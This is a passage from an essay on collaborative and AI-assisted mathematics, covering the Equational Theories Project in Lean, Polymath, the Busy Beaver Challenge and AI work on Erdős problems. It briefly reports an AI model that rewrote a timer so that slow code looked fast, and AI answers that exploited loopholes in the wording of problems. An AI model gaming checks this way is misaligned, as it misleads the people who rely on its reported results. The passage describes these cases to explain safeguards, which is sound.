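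Karpathy chose the score, and it affects what the agent can find. A change that slows the first five minutes of training but pays off after several hours would fail the test. The agent also tunes the program to the computer it runs on, because a faster machine gets through more training in five minutes. adlrocha notes that the results are not supposed to transfer between machines.

This complicates attempts to share the work. Within days of the release, other people had adapted the system, and Varun Mathur of Hyperspace AI had spread it over a peer-to-peer network. In Foldit, a protein has the same score on every player's computer, so a player can safely build on a stranger's solution. In a network of unequal machines, a change that improves one agent's results may worsen another's, so each agent has to test what it copies. Experiments on a home computer can also simply fail. In one user's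 overnight run on a small Apple desktop, 26 of the 35 experiments failed or crashed, although the successful ones consistently pointed towards simpler models.

Karpathy's agent ran continuously for two days rather than in short episodes, though each experiment was short. But for the next experiment it mostly needed the current version of the program, its score and a list of what it had already tried, so a series of fresh episodes could probably do much the same work.

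An agent that can edit code has more ways to exploit a score than a Foldit player has, because it may be able to change the scoring itself. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported in 2025 that a model asked to speed up a program had rewritten the timer to always show a fast result. Developers can prevent this by keeping the scoring code where the agent cannot change it. They would still have to look for flaws in the score, like the one in Rosetta's energy function that experts had missed through years of use.

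## Building a large result from machine-checked proofs

Foldit's players and AlphaEvolve both found ways to exploit the programs that scored them. A proof assistant such as Lean is much harder to exploit, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Mathematicians can therefore use a proof from a stranger or a buggy program without trusting its source. In the Equational Theories Project, over fifty contributors who mostly did not know each other well relied on this to answer more than 22 million mathematical questions.

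Terence Tao launched the project in September 2024, partly to try out a new way of doing mathematics in large groups. According to *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), the organisers chose a problem that suited crowds and computers but still interested researchers. The project's success is therefore evidence only about problems of that kind.

### Laws and counterexamples

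An operation is a rule that takes two things and gives back one, as addition does with numbers. A magma is a set with any operation on it. An equational law is an equation that must hold for every choice of values. If we write ◇ for the operation, the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x means that order doesn't matter, and x = x ◇ x means that combining a thing with itself changes nothing.

One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. For example, x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x, because the first law holds for every y, including y = x. To refute an implication, we need just one magma that obeys the first law and breaks the second.

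Rock-paper-scissors is such a magma. Let x ◇ y be the winner when x plays y, and let a draw give back the same object:

| ◇ | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | rock | paper | rock |
| paper | paper | paper | scissors |
| scissors | rock | scissors | scissors |

The winner doesn't depend on who is named first, so the commutative law holds. The associative law, (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z), does not:

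- (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors = paper ◇ scissors = scissors
- rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) = rock ◇ scissors = rock

So the commutative law does not imply the associative law. The table also obeys x = x ◇ x, so that law does not imply the associative law either. A single table that obeys 20 laws on a list of 4,694 and breaks the rest refutes 20 × 4,674 = 93,480 implications in this way.

The project considered every law that uses the operation at most four times. Leaving out duplicates, there are 4,694 of these, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications between two different laws. The task was to determine whether each one holds and prove the answer in Lean. No general procedure can decide every question of this type, so a program that looks for a proof may run forever without finding one.

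### From 22 million questions to 600,000 proofs

Lean would have taken far too long to check 22 million separate theorems, but most of the answers follow from others. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so nine proofs that link ten laws in a chain establish 45 implications. One refutation can also establish others. If A implies B but not C, then B cannot imply C, because otherwise A would imply C too. Each law also has a mirror image, formed by swapping the two sides of every operation. If one law implies another, the same is true of their mirror images, and if it doesn't, neither do they.

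About 8.2 million of the implications are true, most of them because some laws force a magma to have only one element. One such law is x = y ◇ y. The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so every element equals the same thing. Every law holds in a one-element magma, so x = y ◇ y implies all the others. The project found 1,496 laws that force a magma down to one element. Each implies all 4,694 laws, including itself, so together they account for 1,496 × 4,694, or about 7 million, of the true implications, which is 86% of them.

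Automated theorem provers settled most of the rest. These programs, which are much older than language models, search for proofs by brute calculation. One of them, Vampire, assumes that the statement is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Provers can have bugs, so participants wrote scripts that translated each prover's argument into Lean, which then checked it. Only 10,657 true implications needed a proof of their own.

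The project had Lean proofs of all the true implications by 4 October, its ninth day. In hindsight this half of the task was easy. Bolan and colleagues report that another old prover, Prover9, can find all the consequences of almost any law on the list within a second, so it could do the whole list in little more than an hour.

To refute the false implications, participants first tried every possible table with two, three or four elements, about 4.3 billion in all, which took 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of these tables were enough to refute 13,632,566 implications, about 98% of the false ones. There are about 300 million billion tables with five elements, too many to search in full, so participants had to look for tables of a special form.

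One fruitful form is x ◇ y = ax + by, where a and b are fixed numbers. Take the numbers 0 to 10, let 11 count as 0 again, as on a clock face, and set x ◇ y = x + 7y. We can check by hand that this magma obeys the law x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y), starting from the innermost bracket:

- x ◇ y = x + 7y
- (x ◇ y) ◇ x = 8x + 7y
- ((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y = 8x + 14y
- y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y) = y + 7(8x + 14y) = 56x + 99y

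Since 55 and 99 are multiples of 11, the last line equals x, as the law requires. But 1 ◇ 1 = 8, so the magma does not satisfy x = x ◇ x. A computer could never try all the tables with eleven elements, but with this form it has only 121 choices of a and b to test.

Some contributors found single tables that settled many questions. On 5 October 2024, Kocsis (2024) posted one with 13 rows and 13 columns in *A magma of order < 13*. It refuted many of the implications from one law and its mirror image. Among the laws that nothing else on the list implied, these two had the most open questions. Finding the table took some skill, but nobody needed to know how he found it, because a computer can confirm that it works by trying every combination of values.

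In the end, 586,925 refutations had to be proved directly in Lean, most of them grouped by the table used to prove them. Together with the 10,657 positive proofs, they make up less than 3% of the full list. Programs outside Lean derived the rest from these.

### The hard cases

By 16 October, three weeks after the start, only 362 of the 22 million implications remained undecided. Informal arguments settled the last of them on 21 November, but the Lean proofs were not complete until 14 April 2025. The share of implications settled was therefore a misleading measure of the work remaining. Perhaps two dozen of the refutations needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest, which concerned laws 1729 and 817, took several months to find and formalise. Several contributors wrote its Lean proof, which runs to just over 4,000 lines.

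Part of the difficulty was that some false implications have no finite counterexample. *Less Is More* (2026), a paper about language models judging these same implications, claims that a small finite magma can refute every false one. The project's results contradict this. Consider the whole numbers, positive and negative, with x ◇ y equal to twice x minus half of y, rounding the half down. This magma obeys

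x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z)

but breaks x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x. If x is 1, then 1 ◇ 1 = 2, 2 ◇ 1 = 4, 1 ◇ 4 = 0 and 0 ◇ 1 = 0, when the law requires 1.

Every finite magma that obeys the first law also obeys the second. The proof uses the fact that a rule from a finite set to itself that reaches every element cannot send two elements to the same place. This can fail in an infinite set. For example, halving and rounding down reaches every whole number but sends both 2 and 3 to 1. Just over 800 implications on the list hold for all finite magmas but fail for some infinite one.

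The participants also tried to decide every implication for finite magmas alone, and they succeeded with all but two, which are mirror images of each other. The open question is whether a finite magma that obeys

x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y))

must also obey x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x. When Tao (2024), in *FINITE*, opened a discussion of this case in December 2024, he wrote that the group knew remarkably little about the first law. A year later Bolan and colleagues still listed the question as open. They guessed that a finite counterexample exists, but it resists most of the techniques that worked elsewhere. No solution seems to have appeared since.

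### How a contribution entered the project

In Polymath, human moderators had to review and combine what people wrote, which nobody could have done for 22 million statements. In an earlier project to formalise a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, Tao posted lists of tasks in an online chat and recorded by hand who had claimed which. The Equational Theories Project automated much of this. Its participants talked on Zulip, a chat service, and kept the Lean code in a shared repository on GitHub, a site for software projects. A typical contribution went through five steps:

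1. An organiser posted a task, often after a discussion in the chat.
2. A contributor claimed it by leaving a comment. Software made sure that only one person held a task at a time, and anyone who got stuck could give the task back.
3. The contributor did the work and submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared repository.
4. A program ran Lean on the whole repository with the change included and applied some further checks, while people reviewed the code.
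5. If everything passed, the change became part of the repository.

Contributors also used custom websites to see what was still open. On one, anybody could paste in a multiplication table and see which laws it obeyed. If the table refuted an undecided implication, the site showed how to submit it. Another site displayed the known links of a given law. The sites updated from the Lean files after every change, so nobody had to maintain a list by hand. A newcomer could find a useful task without reading the project's history, whereas that kind of reading took up much of the players' time in Ought's relay.

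The system also made combining the proofs almost automatic. A label marked each Lean theorem that settled an implication, and a program collected these theorems into the overall result. Bolan and colleagues say that other large formalisation projects have since adopted the same way of working, including the Fermat's Last Theorem project.

The writing lagged behind the proofs. When the main goal was complete, Tao (2025) asked for progress reports from the people who had claimed sections of the draft, and the section on finite magmas still had no writer. The paper is dated December 2025, eight months after the last Lean proof.

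### What Lean does not check

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician meant. If someone wants to prove that law A implies law B but misplaces a bracket when typing B into Lean, Lean may accept a valid proof about the wrong law. Only a person who reads the formal statement can catch this mistake.

Something similar happened with the automated provers. If a variable in a Prover9 formula has no explicit "for all", the program applies "for all" to the whole formula, even if the variable belongs to only one part of it. Participants who overlooked this gave the program a different problem from the one they intended, and so obtained false proofs of the last open implication for finite magmas.

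Reviewing was easier here than in most of mathematics because every result had the form "law A implies law B" or "law A does not imply law B". Once people had checked the definition of a magma and the list of laws, they did not need to read hundreds of thousands of statements. In the Freiman–Ruzsa project, by contrast, contributors spent much of the first few days agreeing on how to express the basic concepts in Lean.

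The team also guarded against invalid proofs that Lean might accept. Lean's programming language lets users add some things that the core checker has never examined, so the project replayed every proof with separate checking programs. It allowed only a short list of axioms, partly in case an AI tool submitted a proof that exploited a loophole, and it barred commands that rely on other software being correct.

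Programs outside Lean had no such protection. Bolan and colleagues point out that a small mistake in a script could fill the project with false conjectures and mislead the people working on it. Some errors of this kind did occur, though they do not affect the proofs. In *Counting refutations by tiny magmas* (October 2025), the physicist Le Floch recounted the implications that small tables refute. His totals were a couple of thousand lower than those of the project's script. The published paper states that the 524 tables refute 96.3% of the false implications, but its own counts give 98.4%. It also splits the total into two figures by table size, and these add up to about 128,000 more than the total. People wrote these numbers into the paper without checking them in Lean.

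### The maintainers

Much therefore depended on the maintainers, the coordinators who looked after the repository. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the lead scientist and senior researchers of a large laboratory. They need to know the mathematics well enough to make technical decisions, but spend most of their time organising other people's work. The paper gives them these duties:

- They follow the chat and help new contributors get started.
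- They turn discussions into tasks and make sure that someone takes them on.
- They keep the automatic system running, preferably from several time zones so that someone can repair it at any hour.
- They review all the code, including the scripts outside Lean.
- They write or review the basic definitions and theorem statements, which Lean takes for granted.
- They help people who are stuck on a proof, and suggest shorter ones.
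- They make sure proofs will survive updates to Lean and its library of standard mathematics.
- They keep a log of what has happened, because nobody could easily reconstruct it later from thousands of messages and changes. Tao wrote one every day in the busiest period.

The project began with too few maintainers to review early decisions properly, and some of these became hard to undo. For example, contributors built their own theory of free magmas (roughly, magmas that obey no law except those one imposes) before discovering that Lean's standard library already had one. By then so much code used their version that changing it no longer seemed worth the effort. They also put all the laws in one enormous file, which was awkward to work with. The paper recommends that others set up a team of maintainers before inviting contributors.

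Clicks on a galaxy arrive in a fixed format, and the rest outweigh a few bad ones. In a shared body of code, however, an early decision affects everyone who builds on it. Lean could reject a false proof, but it could not detect that a definition was clumsy or unnecessary.

### Why it worked

Bolan and colleagues list several reasons for the project's success. Some concern the way they ran it:

- They had one clear goal, and could measure progress by counting the implications left.
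- Discussion, code and tasks each had a single home, with common standards.
- They built tools for viewing the unfinished result.
- They welcomed methods that nobody had planned to use. One participant, for instance, brought in a theory of standard forms for expressions that the first participants did not know.

The others are mainly features of the problem:

- Contributors could work on a few implications with one technique, without understanding or relying on anyone else's part.
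- They needed only some general algebra and little knowledge of Lean, so people without graduate training in mathematics could take part.
- The implications ranged from trivial to very hard, so an idea that failed on a hard one often still settled some easier ones.
- Existing theorem provers worked on many of the questions with little adaptation.

An organiser can copy the first group. The second is harder to arrange, because a project on a single hard theorem may have no easy cases for testing ideas. The list comes from the participants of one successful project, and nobody has checked it against similar projects that failed.

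The paper mentions that by using provers to clear the easy cases so early, the project may have missed proofs from which people would have learned more. In one case, contributors worked out an interesting theory to show that a law did not imply certain others. Someone later found finite tables that showed the same thing. If the tables had been found first, nobody would have developed the theory.

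### Language models and older provers in 2024–25

Some participants hoped at first that language models would write many of the proofs. But the older theorem provers were much more effective, and the project largely stopped using language models for proofs. The models helped write code for the websites and completed some lines of Lean. Once, ChatGPT guessed a set of rules for simplifying expressions under a particular law. After participants proved the rules correct, the rules settled every implication from that law. On most of the hard cases, the models suggested nothing beyond what the human participants could already propose.

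Bolan and colleagues limit this finding to the models that were publicly available at the time. The finding also reflects the type of problem, since deriving one short equation from another is what theorem provers do best, and Lean can easily check their work.

A small neural network, given only the text of the laws, was surprisingly good at predicting whether one law implies another. After training on 60% of the implications, it was right on 99.7% of those it had not seen. With only 1% for training, it was still right 99.3% of the time, whereas always answering "false" would be right about 63% of the time. Even at 99.7%, it would get about 66,000 of the 22 million implications wrong, with no indication of which ones. Its guesses could still help a prover choose which implications to try first.

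### The Busy Beaver Challenge

A similar project had recently settled an old question about simple computers. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a short table of rules. Some machines eventually stop, and others run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps a machine with five internal states can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape.

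Volunteers in the Busy Beaver Challenge showed that the fifth Busy Beaver number is 47,176,870. Running the right machine and counting its steps proves that the number is at least this large. The hard part is to show that every other machine either stops sooner or never stops. Running a machine can't show that it never stops, since it might stop at the next step, so each machine that never stops needs a proof. The volunteers analysed about 180 million machines. They checked this analysis with programs in several languages and wrote the final proof in Coq.

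Both projects consisted of a long list of cases, and a good idea could settle a whole family of them at once. In the Busy Beaver Challenge, a contributor could write a program that recognised one way of running forever, and so settle every machine that ran that way. The program might take weeks to write, but others in the project could use its result without having to follow the reasoning.

### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

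Tao has since used the project's results in a contest for AI. In the first stage of the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, which closed to entries on 20 April 2026, people submitted guidance to help language models decide whether one law implies another. He hoped the winning entries would capture the most useful techniques, perhaps including some that work on other problems. The models only had to answer yes or no, so a correct guess counted as much as a proof.

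The second stage has a stricter acceptance test. According to Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software, each answer must include either a Lean proof or a finite magma that refutes the implication, and an automatic judge accepts or rejects it. The contest draws on about 62,000 laws, including those that use the operation five times, so a model cannot look up every answer in the old results. Because refutations must be finite, the contest leaves out false implications that only an infinite magma can refute.

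A follow-up study suggests that experienced members of a project can now do more alone. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (Le Floch, September 2026) examines what happens when the associative law also holds and when several laws apply together. Le Floch found that 653 laws reduce to 122 distinct ones, and that all their combinations give only 456 different theories. He reused the original project's tools for turning provers' output into Lean, and used ChatGPT only for help with Lean's syntax and one mathematical confusion.

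His account also lists what he still did by hand. He chose how to number the laws and how to represent each combination of them, and he planned the search. In Lean, he set up the project and wrote the main theorems. Scripts and provers did nearly everything else and produced 45 megabytes of Lean code.

Formal proofs helped Le Floch find mistakes in his scripts. One script built laws in a form that the numbering system did not recognise, and so wrongly reported that some laws were equivalent. He noticed only when he tried and failed to prove these results in Lean. Another checked whether Prover9 had succeeded by looking for the words "Exiting with 1 proof", and so missed the cases where it had found two. His main theorem is not yet fully proved in Lean. He has proved there that the 456 theories are related as he says, but not yet that they are all different.

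Language models have also become far better at writing Lean. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formal proof of a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The proof assumes only the usual axioms of mathematics. Alexeev apparently had to formalise a good deal of class field theory, a difficult part of number theory that has no short proofs. As recently as 2025, formalising all of that theory seemed unrealistic. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, but anyone can check the proof in Lean, so readers need to rely less than usual on the company's word.

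Even with a machine-checked proof, mathematicians would still have to check that the formal statement is the one Erdős had in mind. Short episodes, or one long one, may now be able to write proofs that would have taken a team of experts years, but someone must still read just as many definitions carefully. Mathematicians may also want more from a result than a formal proof. After AI helped to solve an Erdős problem, sixteen mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, they ask researchers to disclose their use of AI, give credit to earlier work and publish in peer-reviewed journals, and warn them against announcing results before other mathematicians have had a chance to evaluate them.

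## Solving a problem through open online discussion

The Equational Theories Project began with a list of 22 million questions, so its organisers did not have to invent a way of dividing the work. Polymath had no such list. According to *How to build the global mathematics brain* (Aron, 2011), Gowers wanted to know whether many people could solve one problem together, rather than one problem each.

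### Noughts and crosses in many dimensions

Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem for the first attempt. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) reports that he likened it to a solitaire version of noughts and crosses in which the player tries to lose. On a three-by-three grid, for example, the player adds crosses while trying not to fill a row, a column or one particular diagonal. Six crosses are possible if the three empty squares are in different rows and different columns and one of them is on that diagonal. Seven crosses leave only two squares empty, so at least one row is full.

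The game also works in more dimensions. Each square has an address with one digit (1, 2 or 3) per dimension, so 21 is the square in the second row and first column. Nielsen explains in *Introduction to the Polymath Project and “Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers”* that replacing one or more digits of an address with x, and letting x be 1, 2 and 3 in turn, gives a line. For example, 2x gives the second row (21, 22, 23) and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The other diagonal (13, 22, 31) doesn't count, because one digit rises while the other falls.

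| Dimensions | Cells | Most crosses without a line | Share of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 81 | 52 | 64.2% |
| 5 | 243 | 150 | 61.7% |
| 6 | 729 | 450 | 61.7% |

By the theorem, the share of cells a player can fill without completing a line falls towards zero as the grid gains dimensions. With enough dimensions, even a player who fills only 1% of the cells must complete a line. The same holds for grids with more than three cells to a side. Furstenberg and Katznelson proved the theorem in 1991 with ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Gowers asked for a more elementary proof of the case with three cells to a side, and sketched a strategy.

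### Thirty-seven days and a long write-up

He opened the discussion on 1 February 2009 with 38 short observations. In the first 24 hours, six people in four countries posted 24 comments. According to Nielsen, the six were a high-school teacher, a graduate student and four professors. After a week, about 14 people had posted nearly 300 substantive comments, according to Nielsen's *Update on the polymath project*. Meanwhile, Tao had begun a second discussion on his own blog about the largest sets without a line in small dimensions. That discussion produced the last rows of the table.

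On 10 March, Gowers announced that he was confident the group had a proof. The proof covered the full theorem, although he had asked only for a special case. By then, 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments totaling 170,000 words.

That is more than 200 words per comment, rather long for a single idea. Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, a sociological study of the project, also notes that many comments were longer and more detailed than Gowers had envisaged. Participants treated his rule against going away to calculate on paper more as a guiding principle than as a strict rule.

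Gowers told Aron that the discussion helped partly because other people's comments acted as a random stimulus, sending his mind in fruitful directions it might not otherwise have taken. Scientific American adds that mathematicians often spend weeks or months on an approach that another expert would immediately see is hopeless, and that in an open discussion the other expert can tell them.

Jason Dyer, a mathematics teacher in Arizona, could not follow all the advanced arguments, but he worked on Fujimura's problem, a puzzle about removing coins from a triangular grid. The puzzle was not related to the theorem in the way he and others had suspected, but Aron reports that his exploration of it still contributed significantly to the proof. The puzzle was close to a self-contained task because Dyer could understand it without the rest of the argument, though somebody first had to suspect that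 it mattered.

Turning the discussion into a paper took much longer than finding the proof, because the argument was scattered over hundreds of comments. The group posted the paper under the name D.H.J. Polymath in October, about seven months after the announcement, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2012. The group kept its drafts on a wiki. Tao later recommended version control software, which the Equational Theories Project used from the start.

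### Who did the work

Scientific American reported that six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. Other counts are higher because they include people who contributed only a little. Nielsen counted 27 contributors up to the announcement, and Aron reported that a study by the computer scientists Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur covered 39 contributors and 1,228 comments.

In that study, *The Polymath Project* (2011), Cranshaw and Kittur mapped how the comments related to one another and ranked them by their importance to the final proof. They found that a small percentage of users wrote most of the content, which fits the account of six people, but that almost all users contributed something highly influential. Gowers and Tao wrote the most and ranked among the highest, though some people who commented only a few times also had a large effect. Academic seniority did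 not determine how much a person's comments mattered.

Participation in later projects was similarly unequal. In four of the five Polymath projects that researchers have compared in detail, the most active 10% of participants wrote about 80% of the posts. In the other, the most active 20% wrote that share.

The ranking shows that a short comment can matter, but not that a short visit to the discussion is enough to write one. It is based on what people wrote, and someone who posted three comments may have read the discussion for days. The ranking also does not show whether somebody else would soon have made the same point.

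*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues) compared the Polymath projects with "mini-polymaths" to see whether research differs from other hard problems. In the mini-polymaths, Tao invited people to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in the same kind of online discussion. The problems were hard, but everyone knew they had a solution within reach. The researchers found that a few people accounted for a substantially larger share of the activity in the research projects than in the mini-polymaths. A likely reason is that an Olympiad problem needs little background, so a newcomer can catch up quickly.

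Kloumann and colleagues also tested whether people could pick out the comments participants had marked as highlights. Applied mathematics graduate students found this difficult, and the best prediction programs did about as well as the students. Carlsmith's argument for short episodes requires a person to recognise good ideas that they could not have produced. The students were not in the project and saw comments without their full context, so participants may well have done better. Still, mathematically trained outsiders apparently do not always recognise a good research idea.

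### Why the crowd stayed small

Gowers had hoped Polymath would be a massive collaboration and admitted afterwards that it was not. In a post that Nielsen quotes at length, he says he thinks the main reason was that even a small contribution required an understanding of the big picture. He had expected many people to make small contributions and had not properly thought this through. He was unsure whether any large mathematical collaboration would have this problem or only one organised the way Polymath was.

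Nielsen's explanation is that following a conversation takes more effort as more people join it. Beyond some point, participants spend all their time keeping up and have none left for the problem. He guessed that Polymath was near this limit, and past it for some people who would have liked to join.

At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, the discussion's 170,000 words would take more than 11 hours to read, and mathematics takes far longer. The discussion also grew by about 4,600 words a day. A newcomer in the fifth week faced the same problem as late players in Ought's relay, who used up their turns reading the notes. Regular participants struggled too, and Barany quotes one who found it "awfully tough to keep up" with Gowers and Tao.

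Some people were left out of the project from the beginning. Barany points out that it moved so fast that anyone who did not follow the right blogs was unlikely to hear of it in time. He had visited Tao's blog before but learned of the project only in July. Gowers also knew his choice of problem would exclude many potential contributors.

Nielsen compared Polymath with open-source software, which programmers all over the world improve. A new programmer needs to understand only the current code, and often only part of it. Someone joining Polymath had to read much of the discussion, because it contained the results. Software projects also keep public lists of bugs, so a newcomer can choose a small bug to fix. Nielsen thought a similar list of limited problems might help mathematicians, and the Equational Theories Project later used one.

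### What the moderators did

Cranshaw and Kittur concluded that leadership had played an important role in the project's success. Gowers and Tao wrote many of the mathematical comments, but they also did several jobs that a participant could not do by posting an ordinary comment:

- They summarised. After about 100 comments, one of them wrote up the thread and turned loose ideas into mathematical statements. Latecomers could start from the summary, and the wiki collected the main ideas.
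- They opened and closed threads. WordPress, the blogging software, arranged comments by date, which mixed up unrelated lines of argument. After a long discussion and a poll, Gowers split the work between several threads on his blog and Tao's.
- They numbered the comments. Each new thread began at a fresh multiple of 100, so that every numbered mathematical comment had its own number and people could refer to it from anywhere.
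- They steered. Barany found that their frequent assessments strongly shaped which ideas the group pursued, and largely solved the problem of finding the good comments among the rest.
- They checked. Anyone could introduce a mistake, and the only protection was for a moderator to go through the work carefully.

Dropping an unpromising approach may have been the hardest of these to hand over. Anyone could say that an approach looked hopeless, but the others might continue with it. A moderator could leave it out of the next summary and start a thread on something else. Doing this well requires understanding the whole problem, including the approaches that failed weeks earlier.

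Each new contributor added to the work of checking. Hartnett writes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that Tao came to see this as a bottleneck that undermined the original idea of open online collaboration, and that it was one reason he turned to proof assistants. The Equational Theories Project used Lean, a proof assistant, for most of the checks that moderators would otherwise have done.

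The moderators' fame helped as well. Cranshaw suggested that students joined for a rare chance to work with two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Tao disagreed that a project needs a leading mathematician. He said it needs someone willing to put a lot of time and energy into organising the discussion and keeping it coherent. Both may be right, since attracting people and keeping their discussion in order are separate problems.

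### Polymath8: lowering a number

In May 2013, news spread that Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 70 million apart. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs differ by only 2, like 11 and 13, but before Zhang nobody had proved this for any fixed distance. He had made little effort to find the smallest number his method allowed, and Polymath8 set out to lower the 70 million bound.

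Zhang's method uses patterns of offsets. The pattern 0, 2, 6 stands for the numbers n, n + 2 and n + 6. A pattern is usable if no prime always divides at least one of its numbers. This holds for 0, 2, 6 but not for 0, 2, 4, which always includes a multiple of 3. Zhang showed that if a usable pattern has enough offsets, then for infinitely many n at least two of its numbers are prime. These primes are no further apart than the width of the pattern.

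So participants could lower the bound in three ways. They could improve an estimate of how evenly primes are spread, use that estimate more efficiently to reduce the number of offsets needed, or find a narrower pattern with that many offsets. The first two needed expert number theory, while the third was largely a computer search, and anyone could check whether a proposed pattern worked.

| Result | Offsets needed | Bound on the gap |
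|---|---|---|
| Zhang, May 2013 | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Polymath8, July 2013 | 632 | 4,680 |
| James Maynard, November 2013 | 105 | 600 |
| Polymath8, April 2014 | 50 | 246 |

People working on one part needed only a number from the others. If the experts on primes improved their estimate, the next group could use the new value in its own argument, and the people searching for patterns needed to know only how many offsets to aim for. The project's wiki had a table of records, with question marks beside unconfirmed claims and lines through failed ones, so a visitor could learn the current state of the project in a minute.

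Every improvement in Polymath8 also counted, however small. A participant who found a slightly narrower pattern had a new record, whereas a participant with half an idea in the first Polymath project could not tell how far the group was from a proof. Foldit players similarly used a score to guide their search, but most steps in Polymath8 still needed a proof that other mathematicians had to check.

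James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate and was not part of the group, reduced the bound from 4,680 to 600 with a different and simpler method. Tao independently found much the same idea at about the same time. Polymath8 then used the new method to reduce the bound to 246. The group was very good at getting the most out of an existing method, but individuals found the best new one.

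Time spent on such projects did not always help participants' careers. Tao, who already had a secure career, told Scientific American that he had found the first project "more addictive than traditional research". Because the papers appeared under a pseudonym, Nielsen asked how young scientists should report their part when they apply for jobs or grants. The question came up again in 2023, when Tao led volunteers in formalising the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Johan Commelin, who directs Lean's mathematical library, said it was still unclear how the profession would credit such work. Hartnett reports that Tao offered to mention the volunteers' work in letters of reference.

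### Projects that stalled

Several other Polymath projects faded after a short burst of activity. Barany thought the success of the later ones depended on whether their managers and contributors kept up their energy. Kittur told Inverse's *Dream Teams* that the conditions behind the first success were "a bit of a perfect storm", at a time when people were trying out new ways of working together online.

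Some projects produced results without reaching their goal. Polymath4 looked for a fast way to produce a prime number of a given length without using randomness. It did not find one, but its participants published a paper on a related problem.

Polymath5, which Gowers launched in 2010, tackled a question by Erdős about endless sequences of +1 and −1. The running total of the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on never goes above 1, but if we add only every second term (a step size of 2), the total falls without limit. Erdős conjectured that for every such sequence and any limit, however large, some step size gives a running total that goes beyond the limit in the positive or negative direction. A larger limit may need a different step size.

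Participants used computers to find a sequence of 1,124 terms whose totals never went beyond 2 in either direction, which showed that any proof that such sequences cannot continue forever would have to be long. They also reduced the problem to sequences with a special structure in which, for example, the sixth term is the product of the second and the third. This description is approximate, because the reduction also involves randomly chosen sequences and complex numbers. The participants could not solve the problem, and activity died down.

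In September 2015 a reader named Uwe Stroinski commented on Tao's blog that some of Tao's recent work might be connected with the problem. Tao was doubtful at first but soon saw how to use the connection. Within weeks he had a proof that combined the Polymath5 reduction with a recent breakthrough by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł.

The stalled project had therefore done useful work, and a short remark from one reader restarted it. But the remark helped because the person who read it knew both subjects, had taken part in Polymath5, and could finish the argument himself. The reduction stayed in the public record for five years, though we can't tell whether a stranger could have used it the same way.

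### AI and amateurs on the Erdős problems website

The Erdős problems website, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023, comes close to the list of limited problems that Nielsen had wanted. It collects more than a thousand questions that Erdős posed, each with its known status and a page for comments. A visitor can work on one without knowing about the others. Some are famous and extremely hard, but others have received little attention.

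This made the site an obvious place to test language models as they became better at mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad. Mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone then began to experiment with them.

The first big claim about the site came in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Finding the old papers was still useful, since they were scattered through decades of journals.

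A more systematic test followed. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues describe running a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems that the site listed as open. The system first checked its own answers and discarded most of them, and then mathematicians examined the rest. Of 200 answers that the mathematicians could grade:

- 137 were fundamentally wrong.
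- 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős had meant, often because they exploited a loophole in the wording.
- 13 dealt with the real question. Of these, 5 seemed to be new solutions and 8 had already appeared in the literature.

Even after an automatic check, the mathematicians had to read 200 answers to get five apparently new results. Lean could have rejected the 137 wrong answers if the system had written them as formal proofs, but not necessarily the 50 that answered the wrong question. Lean also can't check whether a proof is new. The researchers found novelty hard to establish, and warned that a model might reproduce a published argument from its training data without anyone noticing. They also concluded that the problems they solved had been open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult.

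People and AI systems have also solved problems there together, as Tao describes in his December 2025 blog post *The Story of Erdős Problem #1026*. The question, from 1975, was vaguely worded, so contributors to the site first agreed on a precise version. It can be pictured as a game in which Alice divides her coins into a row of piles of different sizes. Bob may take any set of piles whose sizes only rise or only fall from left to right. The problem is to find the share of the coins he can always get.

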